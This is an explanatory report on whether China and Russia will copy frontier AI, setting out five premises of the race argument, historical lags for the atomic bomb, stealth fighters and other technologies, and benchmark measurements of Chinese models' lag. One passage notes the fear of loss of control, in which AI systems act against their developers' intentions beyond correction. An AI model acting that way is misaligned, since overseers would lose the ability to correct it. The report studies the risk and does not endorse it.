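# Will rival states copy advanced AI, and does the race between them make it riskier?

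## What is the argument that rival states will copy advanced AI?

People who debate AI policy often argue that once companies in one country (in practice the United States) can build a very capable AI system, China, Russia and other authoritarian states will reproduce it, so every government has to keep pace. American politicians and the heads of AI companies mostly use this argument to call for speed. Other people accept nearly the same claims about rivals but conclude that the first country should hold back. The argument contains several claims, some of which could be true while others are false, though people on both sides tend to treat it as a single claim.

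### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make these models by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. That takes months of compute, or computing power, chiefly from advanced chips in large data centres. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. This is a large part of why people expect AI to spread. Some developers give the file away, and their models are called open-weight. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Chinese state newspaper's article on the American debate, mentions two Chinese open-weight models from the summer of 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

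Replication means that a second state, or its companies, reaches a capability that the first already has, whether through independent work, imitation or theft. The lag is the time between the first model with that capability and the second state's first model with it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all of them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says it could be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. Much of the worry about who develops such AI first comes from the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. If that process ran fast, an initial lead of a few months could become an enormous gap.

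The term "security dilemma" comes from international relations. It describes a situation in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. This can happen even if no state wants a conflict. Rendall and colleagues think a security dilemma is likely to arise over AI, because the mere possibility that the first state to reach superintelligence could dominate the world gives every other state a reason to fear the leader.

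### Where the argument came from

Much of the theory comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow "complete world domination", as Mateusz recounts in an essay written at the research organisation Convergence Analysis. If such a lead is possible, states would probably find coming second intolerable.

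Vladimir Putin gave the argument its slogan on 1 September 2017, when he said of AI in a "science lesson" to open the Russian school year: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, credited the remark with moving AI to the forefront of international politics. Putin also called a monopoly "strongly undesirable" and promised that Russia, if it led, would share its know-how with the whole world. Some outlets still took the remark as a plan for Russian conquest, but Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, pointed out at the time that this was not quite what Putin said.

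Putin returned to the subject at a conference on 26 November 2026, and Russian outlets reported his remarks differently. Infox.ru's *Страна-лидер в ИИ станет властелином миро* (2026) reported that he repeated his old line and recalled having said it ten years before. RBC's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026) reported that he revised it, saying that even the newest models do not guarantee superiority unless people and autonomous systems work together. *Putin revela las claves para liderar el desarrollo de la IA* (2026), from the Spanish service of the state broadcaster RT, reported much the same qualification, so Putin probably made both points.

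For years, talk in Washington of an AI race was hard to distinguish from talk of ordinary economic competition. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned the Senate in May 2023 that regulation could slow American industry so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Mateusz dates the shift towards a contest for world dominance to 2024 and attributes it mostly to two essays, one by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner and one by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. MeriTalk reported that the first was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program", named after the wartime project that built the American atomic bomb, to race to AGI. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners, described broad support in both parties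 for outcompeting China, at a time when neither Congress nor the Trump administration intended to regulate the industry much.

On the day the recommendation came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely called the evidence for it "threadbare" in The Obsolete Newsletter. The commission had cited no evidence that the Chinese government was pursuing AGI to gain a decisive advantage over the United States.

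### Five premises

Lovely's objection hits one link in the argument and leaves the others alone. To see which links bear the weight, it helps to write them out:

1. Rivals can reproduce the capability.
2. Their governments want it.
3. Being behind is costly enough to compel them to keep up.
4. The pressure to keep up makes developers less careful.
5. Restraint by one state does not stop the rest.

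Premise 1, that rivals can reproduce a capability, is the easiest of these to measure. Short lags between the leader's models and the follower's would support it, especially if they recur over several generations of models and on tests for which the follower could not prepare. A record of states copying earlier technologies that their owners tried hard to guard would also support it. A lag that grows as models need more compute would count against it, as would the success of export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to named countries. Public comparisons may make the follower look closer than it is, because a leader may hold a better model in-house than any it has released.

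What governments want (premise 2) is harder to judge. Budgets, laws and the allocation of scarce chips are better evidence than speeches. Putin has called a ban on AI impossible and urged Russia to build its own "sovereign" AI, and a "patriotic" lesson for Russian schools included these remarks, according to Meduza (2024). The remarks suggest that Russia wants AI of some kind, but they are weak evidence that it wants AGI, since a government can spend heavily on AI for factories, surveillance and drones without aiming for AGI. Companies' ambitions can also differ from their government's. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that laboratory heads in China talk openly about recursive self-improvement, while the Communist Party's theory journal warned in November 2026 that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival.

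The ease of copying is in tension with premise 3, that being behind harms a state. If a follower can catch up cheaply in six months, being six months behind may do it little harm, unless the leader can do something irreversible in the meantime. Military or economic gains that a follower could not undo by catching up later would be good evidence for the premise. States that stay behind and do well enough by buying, renting or downloading other people's models would be evidence against it. But governments act on the harm they expect, and a mistaken fear can compel them as strongly as a sound one. A crash programme launched in response to a rival's advance would therefore show that a government felt compelled to act, but not whether it was right to.

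Rendall and colleagues describe how a race leads to carelessness (premise 4). It leaves less time to work out how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, diverts money and staff from that work, encourages secrecy, and makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on safety. They most fear loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways that people cannot correct. Evidence for the premise would include developers shortening their tests or dropping safeguards after a rival's release, especially if internal documents tied the decision to the rival. A developer holding back a finished model while its competitors released theirs would be evidence against it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that commercial competition drives a "race to the bottom" but argues that a leading company can also raise its competitors' standards,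 because recruits and customers favour firms with responsible practices and competitors then copy those practices. Amodei runs one of the competing firms and so has an interest in this account, but outsiders can check it against what the competitors did.

The claim about restraint (premise 5) could mean that if one state holds back, its rivals continue at the same speed, or only that they still reach advanced AI eventually. The case for speed needs something close to the first reading. A national pause that didn't slow rivals would support that reading, while rivals slowing down when the leader did, or an agreement that states could verify and kept to, would count against it. In November 2026 Donald Trump said after meeting Xi Jinping that the two would "do some joint guardrails" for AI, but China's record of the meeting is short and adds little, as jacquesthibs notes. Such an announcement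 is weak evidence either way.

### Build first, or do not build

In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk voiced similar views. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, answered with the copying argument. He told CNN in a discussion of regulation that "China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Two days later he ruled out a moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China" and said that the companies could regulate themselves (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*). Johnson allowed that independent auditors and more transparency would be useful.

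Amodei disagrees with Johnson about the pace of AI development but agrees with him about rival states. In his November essay, he proposes slowing frontier development, though he rejects stopping or pausing it, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The premise that restraint is futile therefore appears in arguments both against regulation and for slowing down, which suggests that it does less to settle policy than either man's audience might think.

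Others argue that America should hold back because its rivals will soon have whatever it builds. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, focuses on theft. In July 2026 a security startup broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts, and a state's hackers could presumably do better. If an American company built an AI system that could do AI research better than people, and China stole it, the American lead would vanish just when the company most needed time for safety work. Harjas concludes that America should not let its companies develop more advanced AI until they can keep such attackers out. Good enough security would answer this argument but not a broader version of it, because rivals also learn from published research, from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and from knowing that something can be done.

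The same premises can lead to different conclusions, mostly because people leave out when the rival would get the capability if the leader never built it. In an invented example, an American company could reach a dangerous capability in 2028, and a Chinese company would match it in 2029. If the Chinese company would have got there in 2029 anyway, American restraint gives up a year's lead and delays nobody, which fits Johnson's conclusion. If the Chinese company would have needed until 2035 without an American model to imitate or steal, building first gains a one-year lead but brings the rival's date forward by six years, which fits Harjas's conclusion. Rivals can reproduce the capability in both cases.

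Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it on making the technology safe, so the danger of losing control becomes a reason to race. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes the government would be willing to use its lead that way, and that China would do nothing while America approached superintelligence. The plan also works only if China takes a long time to catch up. Anyone who believes both that China can copy anything within months and that being first is worth almost any risk needs to explain what the leader would do in those months.

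Both conclusions also treat the rivals' intentions as fixed, but the security dilemma suggests that one state's actions can change what the other intends. Mateusz argues that an American crash programme might set off the Chinese effort that its sponsors say they are responding to. Calls to slow down can also look hostile. The experts whom Qi interviewed for the Global Times saw no real difference between Johnson's refusal to slow down and Amodei's wish to, and took both as attempts to contain China. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," said one of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua. The Global Times is a state newspaper and chose which experts to interview, but their suspicion has some basis, because Amodei was asking for tighter controls on chip exports to China as well as a slower pace.

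### Who is racing, and to where?

People use "the AI race" for competition between companies, between states and between armed forces, and evidence about one of these is often used to support claims about another. Companies compete for customers, staff and investment, and an American company's closest competitor is usually another American company. States compete for wealth and influence, largely through subsidies, export controls, power stations and espionage rather than by building models themselves. Armed forces compete to field systems that work in war, many of which use AI much narrower than a frontier model. Putin's other prediction in 2017, that drones would decide future wars, was about this military competition. If OpenAI rushed a release because Google was about to launch something, that would be evidence that competition makes developers careless, but it wouldn't be evidence about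 China.

The word "race" is also a problem because it implies a finish line. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a country would have to lead in, by how much, and for how long. A slightly better model would not necessarily bring military domination, because manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics still matter. Reaching AGI is a poor test of who has won, since people define it differently. The 2024 commission's AGI would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", while for Rendall and colleagues it need only match the most competent people on most tasks. A country could meet one of these definitions long before the other, and no one would have the authority to decide whether it had won.

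Some critics of racing also assume that the race has a finish line. Mateusz quotes a description of it as a "suicide race", in which everyone loses if anyone crosses the line. That may be right if recursive self-improvement quickly gives one side a superintelligence that nobody can control. But Mateusz also considers the case in which no attainable system gives either side a decisive advantage. The two powers might then keep matching each other's advances for years, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons, acquiring more dangerous technology without being able to use it to win.

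## How quickly did rivals copy earlier strategic technologies?

Rivals have not always copied strategic technologies quickly. The Soviet Union soon copied the atomic bomb, and people who expect rivals to copy AI often point to that example. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, doubts that the United States could keep a monopoly on superintelligence, "just as it could not keep it over the bomb". But China worked on a stealth fighter for two decades and still fell short, several states started nuclear weapons programmes and then gave them up, and the United States twice raced against a rival that was making little effort to compete.

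### The Soviet bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, just over four years later. The two devices were nearly identical in design, according to *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history.

The resemblance is explained by spies, the most useful of whom was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who went to the Los Alamos bomb laboratory with the British team in 1944. Fuchs told the Soviets about implosion, the use of conventional explosives to squeeze nuclear material until it detonates, and gave them a sketch of the bomb showing its components and important dimensions (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). He also reported that plutonium atoms split spontaneously, which affects how a bomb must work. Soviet physicists could not have measured this themselves because they had no plutonium.

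Historians disagree about how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union. OSTI estimates that all the espionage together saved at least 12 to 18 months, while Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents, puts it at a year or two. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone. If these estimates are roughly right, the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb by about the end of 1951 even without spies.

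The Soviet Union could have done so because it already had good physicists. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet bomb, says that two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, calculated around 1941 that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium. They relied on a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had published openly. When British and American articles on fission later suddenly stopped appearing, a young Soviet physicist noticed their absence and wrote to Stalin to warn him.

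The Soviet Union spent most of the four years obtaining materials and building plants. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get its uranium, and it found the large deposits in its zone of Germany only in 1946. Engineers had to shut their first plutonium production reactor for a year, and they produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. By then more than 600,000 people worked on the project, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, had originally aimed to have a bomb in 1947. The Soviets took four years to copy a bomb that the Americans had first built in roughly three years of all-out work.

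The Soviet Union took three years to match the design of the American hydrogen bomb. The United States tested its bomb in November 1952, and the Soviets first tested an equivalent design, which Holloway thinks they worked out for themselves, in November 1955. They had tested an earlier thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, "a scant nine months" after the American test in the words of CIA historians quoted in the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. But that weapon yielded about 400 kilotons, compared with ten megatons for the American one, and its design could not be scaled up indefinitely.

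### Who saw it coming

The CIA overestimated how long the Soviet Union would take to build an atomic bomb, which it first tested in August 1949. In October 1946, CIA analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, and their forecast became less accurate with further study. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to President Truman, gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date and mid-1953 as the most probable. Analysts repeated that forecast five days before the Soviet test and again three weeks after it. Burr attributes the second repetition to their detachment from scientific intelligence work.

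Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces the error largely to how the analysts judged the Soviet uranium supply. The United States and Britain had bought up the high-grade ore outside the Soviet Union and restricted exports of equipment for processing it, and the analysts believed this was working, despite evidence that it was not. A chemical works at Bitterfeld in eastern Germany was sending the Soviets 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which is used to make uranium metal. That was enough for as much as 60 tons of uranium a month, while the United States produced only three to five tons of the calcium a year. In June 1947 the analysts noted the calcium, observed that known Soviet ore reserves could not support a programme of that size, and concluded that the programme was going badly.

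Espionage explains only part of the CIA's forecasting error. Even if spying saved the Soviets two full years, they would have tested a bomb without it in August 1951, nearly two years before the CIA's most probable date. The date was also fairly easy to forecast. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* points out that the forecasters had only one adversary to consider and everyone already knew that the weapon worked, which makes the problem much easier than predicting AGI.

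Seven scientists on the American project made a more accurate forecast before anyone had tested a bomb. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) told the government in June 1945 that after the first demonstration other nations might need "three or four years to overcome our present head start". They reasoned that the basic physics was common knowledge, that Soviet scientists were good enough to retrace the American steps, and that a country covering a fifth of the world's land probably had uranium somewhere. It may have helped that they did not put much weight on surveys of known deposits. Still, their success is weak evidence for their method, because forecasts varied so widely that somebody was likely to be about right. According to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), which draws on a book by the historian Michael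 Gordin, the Air Force also got the date right, while many scientists expected 1952 and some expected 1970.

A related forecast by the scientists was less accurate. They expected other countries to take eight or ten years to catch up with America if it kept working hard. Holloway puts the Soviet stockpile at about a tenth of the American one for most of the 1950s. Matching the American arsenal took the Soviets much longer than building a first bomb, and they set out to do it only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

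Franck and colleagues also argued that if an arms race was inevitable, America should delay showing the bomb to the world, so that other nations would join the race reluctantly and on the basis of guesswork. Later events mostly support their argument. Stalin had known about the American project for years, yet in May 1945 Kurchatov's laboratory was asking for just 400 more staff. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority. Holloway believes that Stalin would have wanted a bomb in any case, so American restraint would probably have delayed the Soviet bomb for an unknown time without preventing it.

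### Battleships and stealth fighters

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that copying weapons used to be much easier than it is now. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, which made all existing battleships obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany had comparable ships within three to five years, even though its navy had ignored intelligence about the design and its chief admiral had obstructed research on turbines. It caught up because German firms could apply what they knew about steel and chemicals to warships.

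A century later, China tried to match the F-22, a stealth fighter that the United States brought into service in 2005. China had far more help than Germany. Its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters. It obtained an American stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia, recruited engineers from Western aerospace companies, and spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. Its J-20 entered service in 2017 with an underpowered engine, after its intended engine exploded in a ground test. Gilli and Gilli judge that the J-20 was easier to detect than the F-22 and had weaker software. It was not especially cheap either, at an estimated $100–120 million per aircraft, compared with about $143 million for an F-22.

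A state needs laboratories, test facilities and experienced staff before it can use a stolen design. The Soviet Union learned from a spy ring how America made its quiet submarine propellers, but its milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. Much of the knowledge needed to copy a technology is also tacit, meaning that people acquire it by doing the work and cannot fully write it down. The United States once lost the ability to make a material for its nuclear warheads. Most of the experts had left and the records were incomplete, so recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

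The comparison with Germany is somewhat unfair to China. Gilli and Gilli count their "twenty years" for the J-20 from the start of the Chinese programme, but the F-22 also took about twenty years from start to service. The J-20 entered service twelve years after the F-22. That lag is still several times Germany's, and in 2019 China had yet to produce an aircraft equal to the F-22. However, two cases cannot establish a trend across a century, and the evidence stops in early 2019, so it supports a long lag but not a permanent one.

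### Rivals who were not running

The scientists who started the American bomb project feared a German bomb, but they overestimated the German project. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Belfield and Ruhl 2022) recounts that Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942 because German experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to be of use in the war. Steury writes that the German physicist Werner Heisenberg was "on the verge of building a bomb" when the Americans captured him, but that is hard to believe. Lowenhaupt's CIA history, *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, describes the German scientists as just short of a self-sustaining chain reaction in a reactor, a step the Americans had taken in December 1942. Holloway cites an estimate that only about a thousand people worked on the German project.

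Belfield and Ruhl think the American scientists were right to start work on the bomb, given how little they knew. But better information might not have stopped them. A historian writing on the blog Restricted Data concludes that little would have changed even if Heisenberg had plainly told the Allies that Germany was not building a bomb. The American project had too much momentum by then, and few people would have believed Heisenberg without proof.

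The "missile gap" was a similar mistake in peacetime. In the late 1950s American experts believed that the Soviet Union had a dangerous lead in intercontinental missiles. They had some reason to, since the Soviets had flown the first such missile in August 1957, more than a year before an American one flew its full range. But in 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had deployed only four, all at one site, against about forty American missiles. According to Belfield and Ruhl, the Army and Navy had doubted the gap, but officials sidelined their objections. America's rush to close the supposed gap hastened the arrival of weapons that leave a president only minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of attack.

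Other states left the nuclear race deliberately. Sweden ran a weapons programme and dropped it in the 1960s. South Korea and Taiwan gave theirs up under American pressure, and South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. These cases are good evidence that a state able to copy a weapon will not necessarily do so. They are weaker evidence about China or Russia, because South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States for protection, which made its pressure hard to resist.

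### A rival who did not stop

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best historical case for the view that restraint is futile. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other states signed a convention banning them. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of institutes disguised as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments grasped the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

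The convention had no inspectors, so the Soviets ran little risk of formal exposure. Some of them also seem to have believed they were still in a race. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The case is evidence against relying on unverified promises more than against restraint in general. The United States also lost little by stopping, because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and its leaders doubted that germs were much use in war. A country that gave up a technology it badly needed could not count on losing so little.

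### The cases side by side

The lags below run from the first holder's test or entry into service to the follower's, except where the follower never got that far.

| Technology | First holder | Follower | Lag | Route | What slowed the follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought battleship | Britain, 1906 | Germany | 3–5 years | Own industry, some British equipment | Navy's neglect of turbines and long-range gunnery |
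| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union | 4 years | Espionage, own physics and industry | Uranium supply, plutonium production |
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Germany | Never finished | Own physics | 1942 decision not to try, few resources |
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan | Never finished | Own research, foreign technology | Political choice, American pressure on the two Asian states |
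| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union | 9 months to a weaker design, 3 years to an equivalent | Mostly own design | Late start, need for an atomic bomb first |
| Intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States | About 15 months to a full-range flight | Own programme | Little: it led about ten to one by 1961 |
| Stealth fighter | United States, 2005 | China | 12 years to an inferior aircraft | Espionage, purchases, own research | Engines, software, tacit know-how |
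| Biological weapons after the ban | None: the United States had stopped | Soviet Union | None | Continued its own programme | Little: the convention had no inspectors |

### What set the lag, and how much carries over to AI

Secrecy could have delayed the Soviet bomb by a year or two at most, even if perfect security had kept out every spy. The most important secret was that a bomb could be built, and the bombing of Hiroshima revealed it. Steury calls the certainty that a bomb would work an "incalculable advantage" for the Soviets. AI companies likewise reveal that a new ability is possible each time they release a model that has it. A company that kept its best model to itself would reveal less, though its staff would still talk to outsiders and change jobs.

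The need for know-how is only partly a barrier to copying AI. A rival with a fighter's blueprints still has to build the aircraft, whereas an AI model's weights are the finished product. Gilli and Gilli count software among the hardest parts of a fighter to imitate because an imitator has to write and test its own for its own aircraft, a step that copying a model's weights avoids. However, the weights would not contain everything the developers learned in training the model. A rival would need much of that knowledge to build the next model, so a state that relied on theft alone would have to keep stealing new ones.

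Chips are much more like jet engines or submarine propellers. Making the most advanced ones takes extremely precise machines that very few companies can build, and a design is of little use without them. This is a reason to expect export controls on chips to hold better than the attempt to corner uranium, which failed because the Soviets found plenty of uranium once they looked for it. But anyone who estimates Chinese progress from the chips China is supposed to have could easily repeat the CIA's mistake. Its analysts estimated Soviet progress from the uranium the Soviets were supposed to have, and explained away the calcium evidence.

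The cost of facilities and equipment also affects what a follower can do after it catches up. Running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it, but running it for millions of users, or as a large workforce of AI researchers, takes a great many. A rival could therefore match the leader's best model fairly soon but remain far behind in how much it can use the model. Similarly, the Soviet Union had the bomb in 1949 but had a tenth of the American stockpile for most of the next decade.

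Motive may have mattered more than any of these. In October 1941 a Soviet agent sent Moscow a British report explaining that a bomb was feasible, but nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap. In the summer of 1949 Soviet physicists told Beria that a hydrogen bomb was probably possible, but nothing happened until Truman announced an American one. A rival copies a technology quickly only if its government badly wants it, so a long lag may only mean that the government has not started trying. That can change within weeks. Stalin ordered the crash programme to build an atomic bomb two weeks after Hiroshima, and signed the decrees for a hydrogen bomb within a month of Truman's announcement.

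## How far behind the American frontier are Chinese models?

Through most of 2025 and 2026, the best Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind the best publicly available American models. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, finds that American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023. By comparison, the Soviet Union took four years to copy the atomic bomb. However, estimates of the lag for a single model can differ by several months, and some of the most quoted figures do not measure time.

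### How to measure a lag

The basic way to measure the gap is to choose a score on a test, find the dates when an American and a Chinese company first released a model that reached it, and subtract. Models get close to full marks on a test within one to three years, after which the test no longer distinguishes between them. Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

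The index uses item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each AI model an ability score and each test a difficulty score, choosing the values that best predict the results. Models can therefore be compared without all taking the same tests, and a good result on a hard test counts for more.

For example, OpenAI released o1 on 17 December 2024, and it scored 142.67 in Epoch AI's data. On 28 May 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an update of its R1 model that scored 141.75. Alibaba passed o1 on 25 July 2025 with a version of Qwen3 that scored 145.26. By these scores, the lag at o1's level was a little over seven months. But the margin of error on DeepSeek's score is more than two points either way, so the R1 update may have matched o1 in May, which would make the lag a little over five months.

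We can also measure the gap by asking how long ago an American model was as good as a new Chinese one. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is how long China will take to match America's best current model. It matters more to a government worried about a race, but nobody can measure it until China has matched that model.

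### The measurements, newest first

The American frontier in December 2026 consists mainly of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 models. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared them with new Chinese models on 206 very hard tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and AI research. Astra came first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first four places, and two versions of Gemini 4 came fifth and sixth with 10.9% and 10.1%. The best Chinese model therefore scored at most 10.1%, about half of Astra's score. The difference in ability is probably larger than the difference in scores, because safety filters stopped Astra and Fable from attempting some of the tasks.

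GDPx came out only on 1 November 2026, so it cannot yet show how many months Chinese models lag behind the American frontier. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that the lag could be up to nine months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, made the most thorough public measurements earlier in the year. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of four months.

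*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch's index to compare open-weight models with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind, compared with three months in an October 2025 analysis. This is only a rough guide to how far behind China is, since Chinese companies make many, but not all, of the leading open-weight models.

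CAISI (2026) found a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It ran the model on nine tests covering hacking, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and concluded that V4 was about as good as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. V4 scored 800 on CAISI's scale, and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve it about 93% of the time.

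Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, by contrast, put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). Epoch's own comparison of the two countries, with data up to December 2025, found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

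### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that worked through a problem at length before answering, on 20 January 2025. OpenAI had introduced the first such models only four months earlier. R1 was cheaper than similar American models, and its release sent stock markets around the world into turmoil, as ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports.

R1 was close to the frontier, scoring 139.33 on Epoch's index, above OpenAI's o1-mini from September 2024 and about three points below o1. But DeepSeek did not stay that close, since its May update still fell just short of o1. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's models later in 2025, they trailed American ones in performance, security and even cost. Claims that R1 was cheap were also partly true. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the compute used to train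 o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess, and adds that many claims about R1's low cost were overstated.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused a similar stir when the company announced it on 16 July 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than any earlier open-weight model. Moonshot published results on 35 tests, and K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional view that Chinese models lag American ones by six to eight months.

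K3 was a good model, but later tests mostly restored the conventional view. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than a version of GPT-5.2 that was seven months old. scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 on Epoch's index, which put K3 between two OpenAI models released 4.4 and 5.3 months before it. Some of the results behind that score came from Moonshot, so it may be slightly too high. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Kimi K3* that a preliminary score put K3 exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models.

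K3 was further behind in hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models got to step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two strongest American models finished it in six and seven out of ten. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious kind of break-in. The best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws. These tests were preliminary and covered only one skill, though one that matters a great deal to governments.

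By mid-September K3 had dropped from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis's ranking, as American companies released newer models. A company that is behind tends to look closest to the frontier on the day it releases a model, which is also when most people write about the gap.

### Why the estimates disagree

Developers choose which results to publish, and they can tune a model to well-known tests. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 looked about as good as American models that were two months old, but in CAISI's tests it looked eight months behind. CAISI included two tests whose questions are not public: PortBench, in which models rewrite programs in other programming languages, and a set of visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

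| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions, public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles, not public) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking, public) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 was close on the public software test and far behind on the private one, as one would expect if DeepSeek had tuned it to familiar problems. GLM-5.2 showed the same pattern two months later, with 75% on SWE-Bench Verified and 42% on PortBench. But tuning cannot be the whole explanation, because V4 also did badly on the hacking test, which is public. The science questions are now so easy that all three models get most of them right, which hides differences that appear on harder tests.

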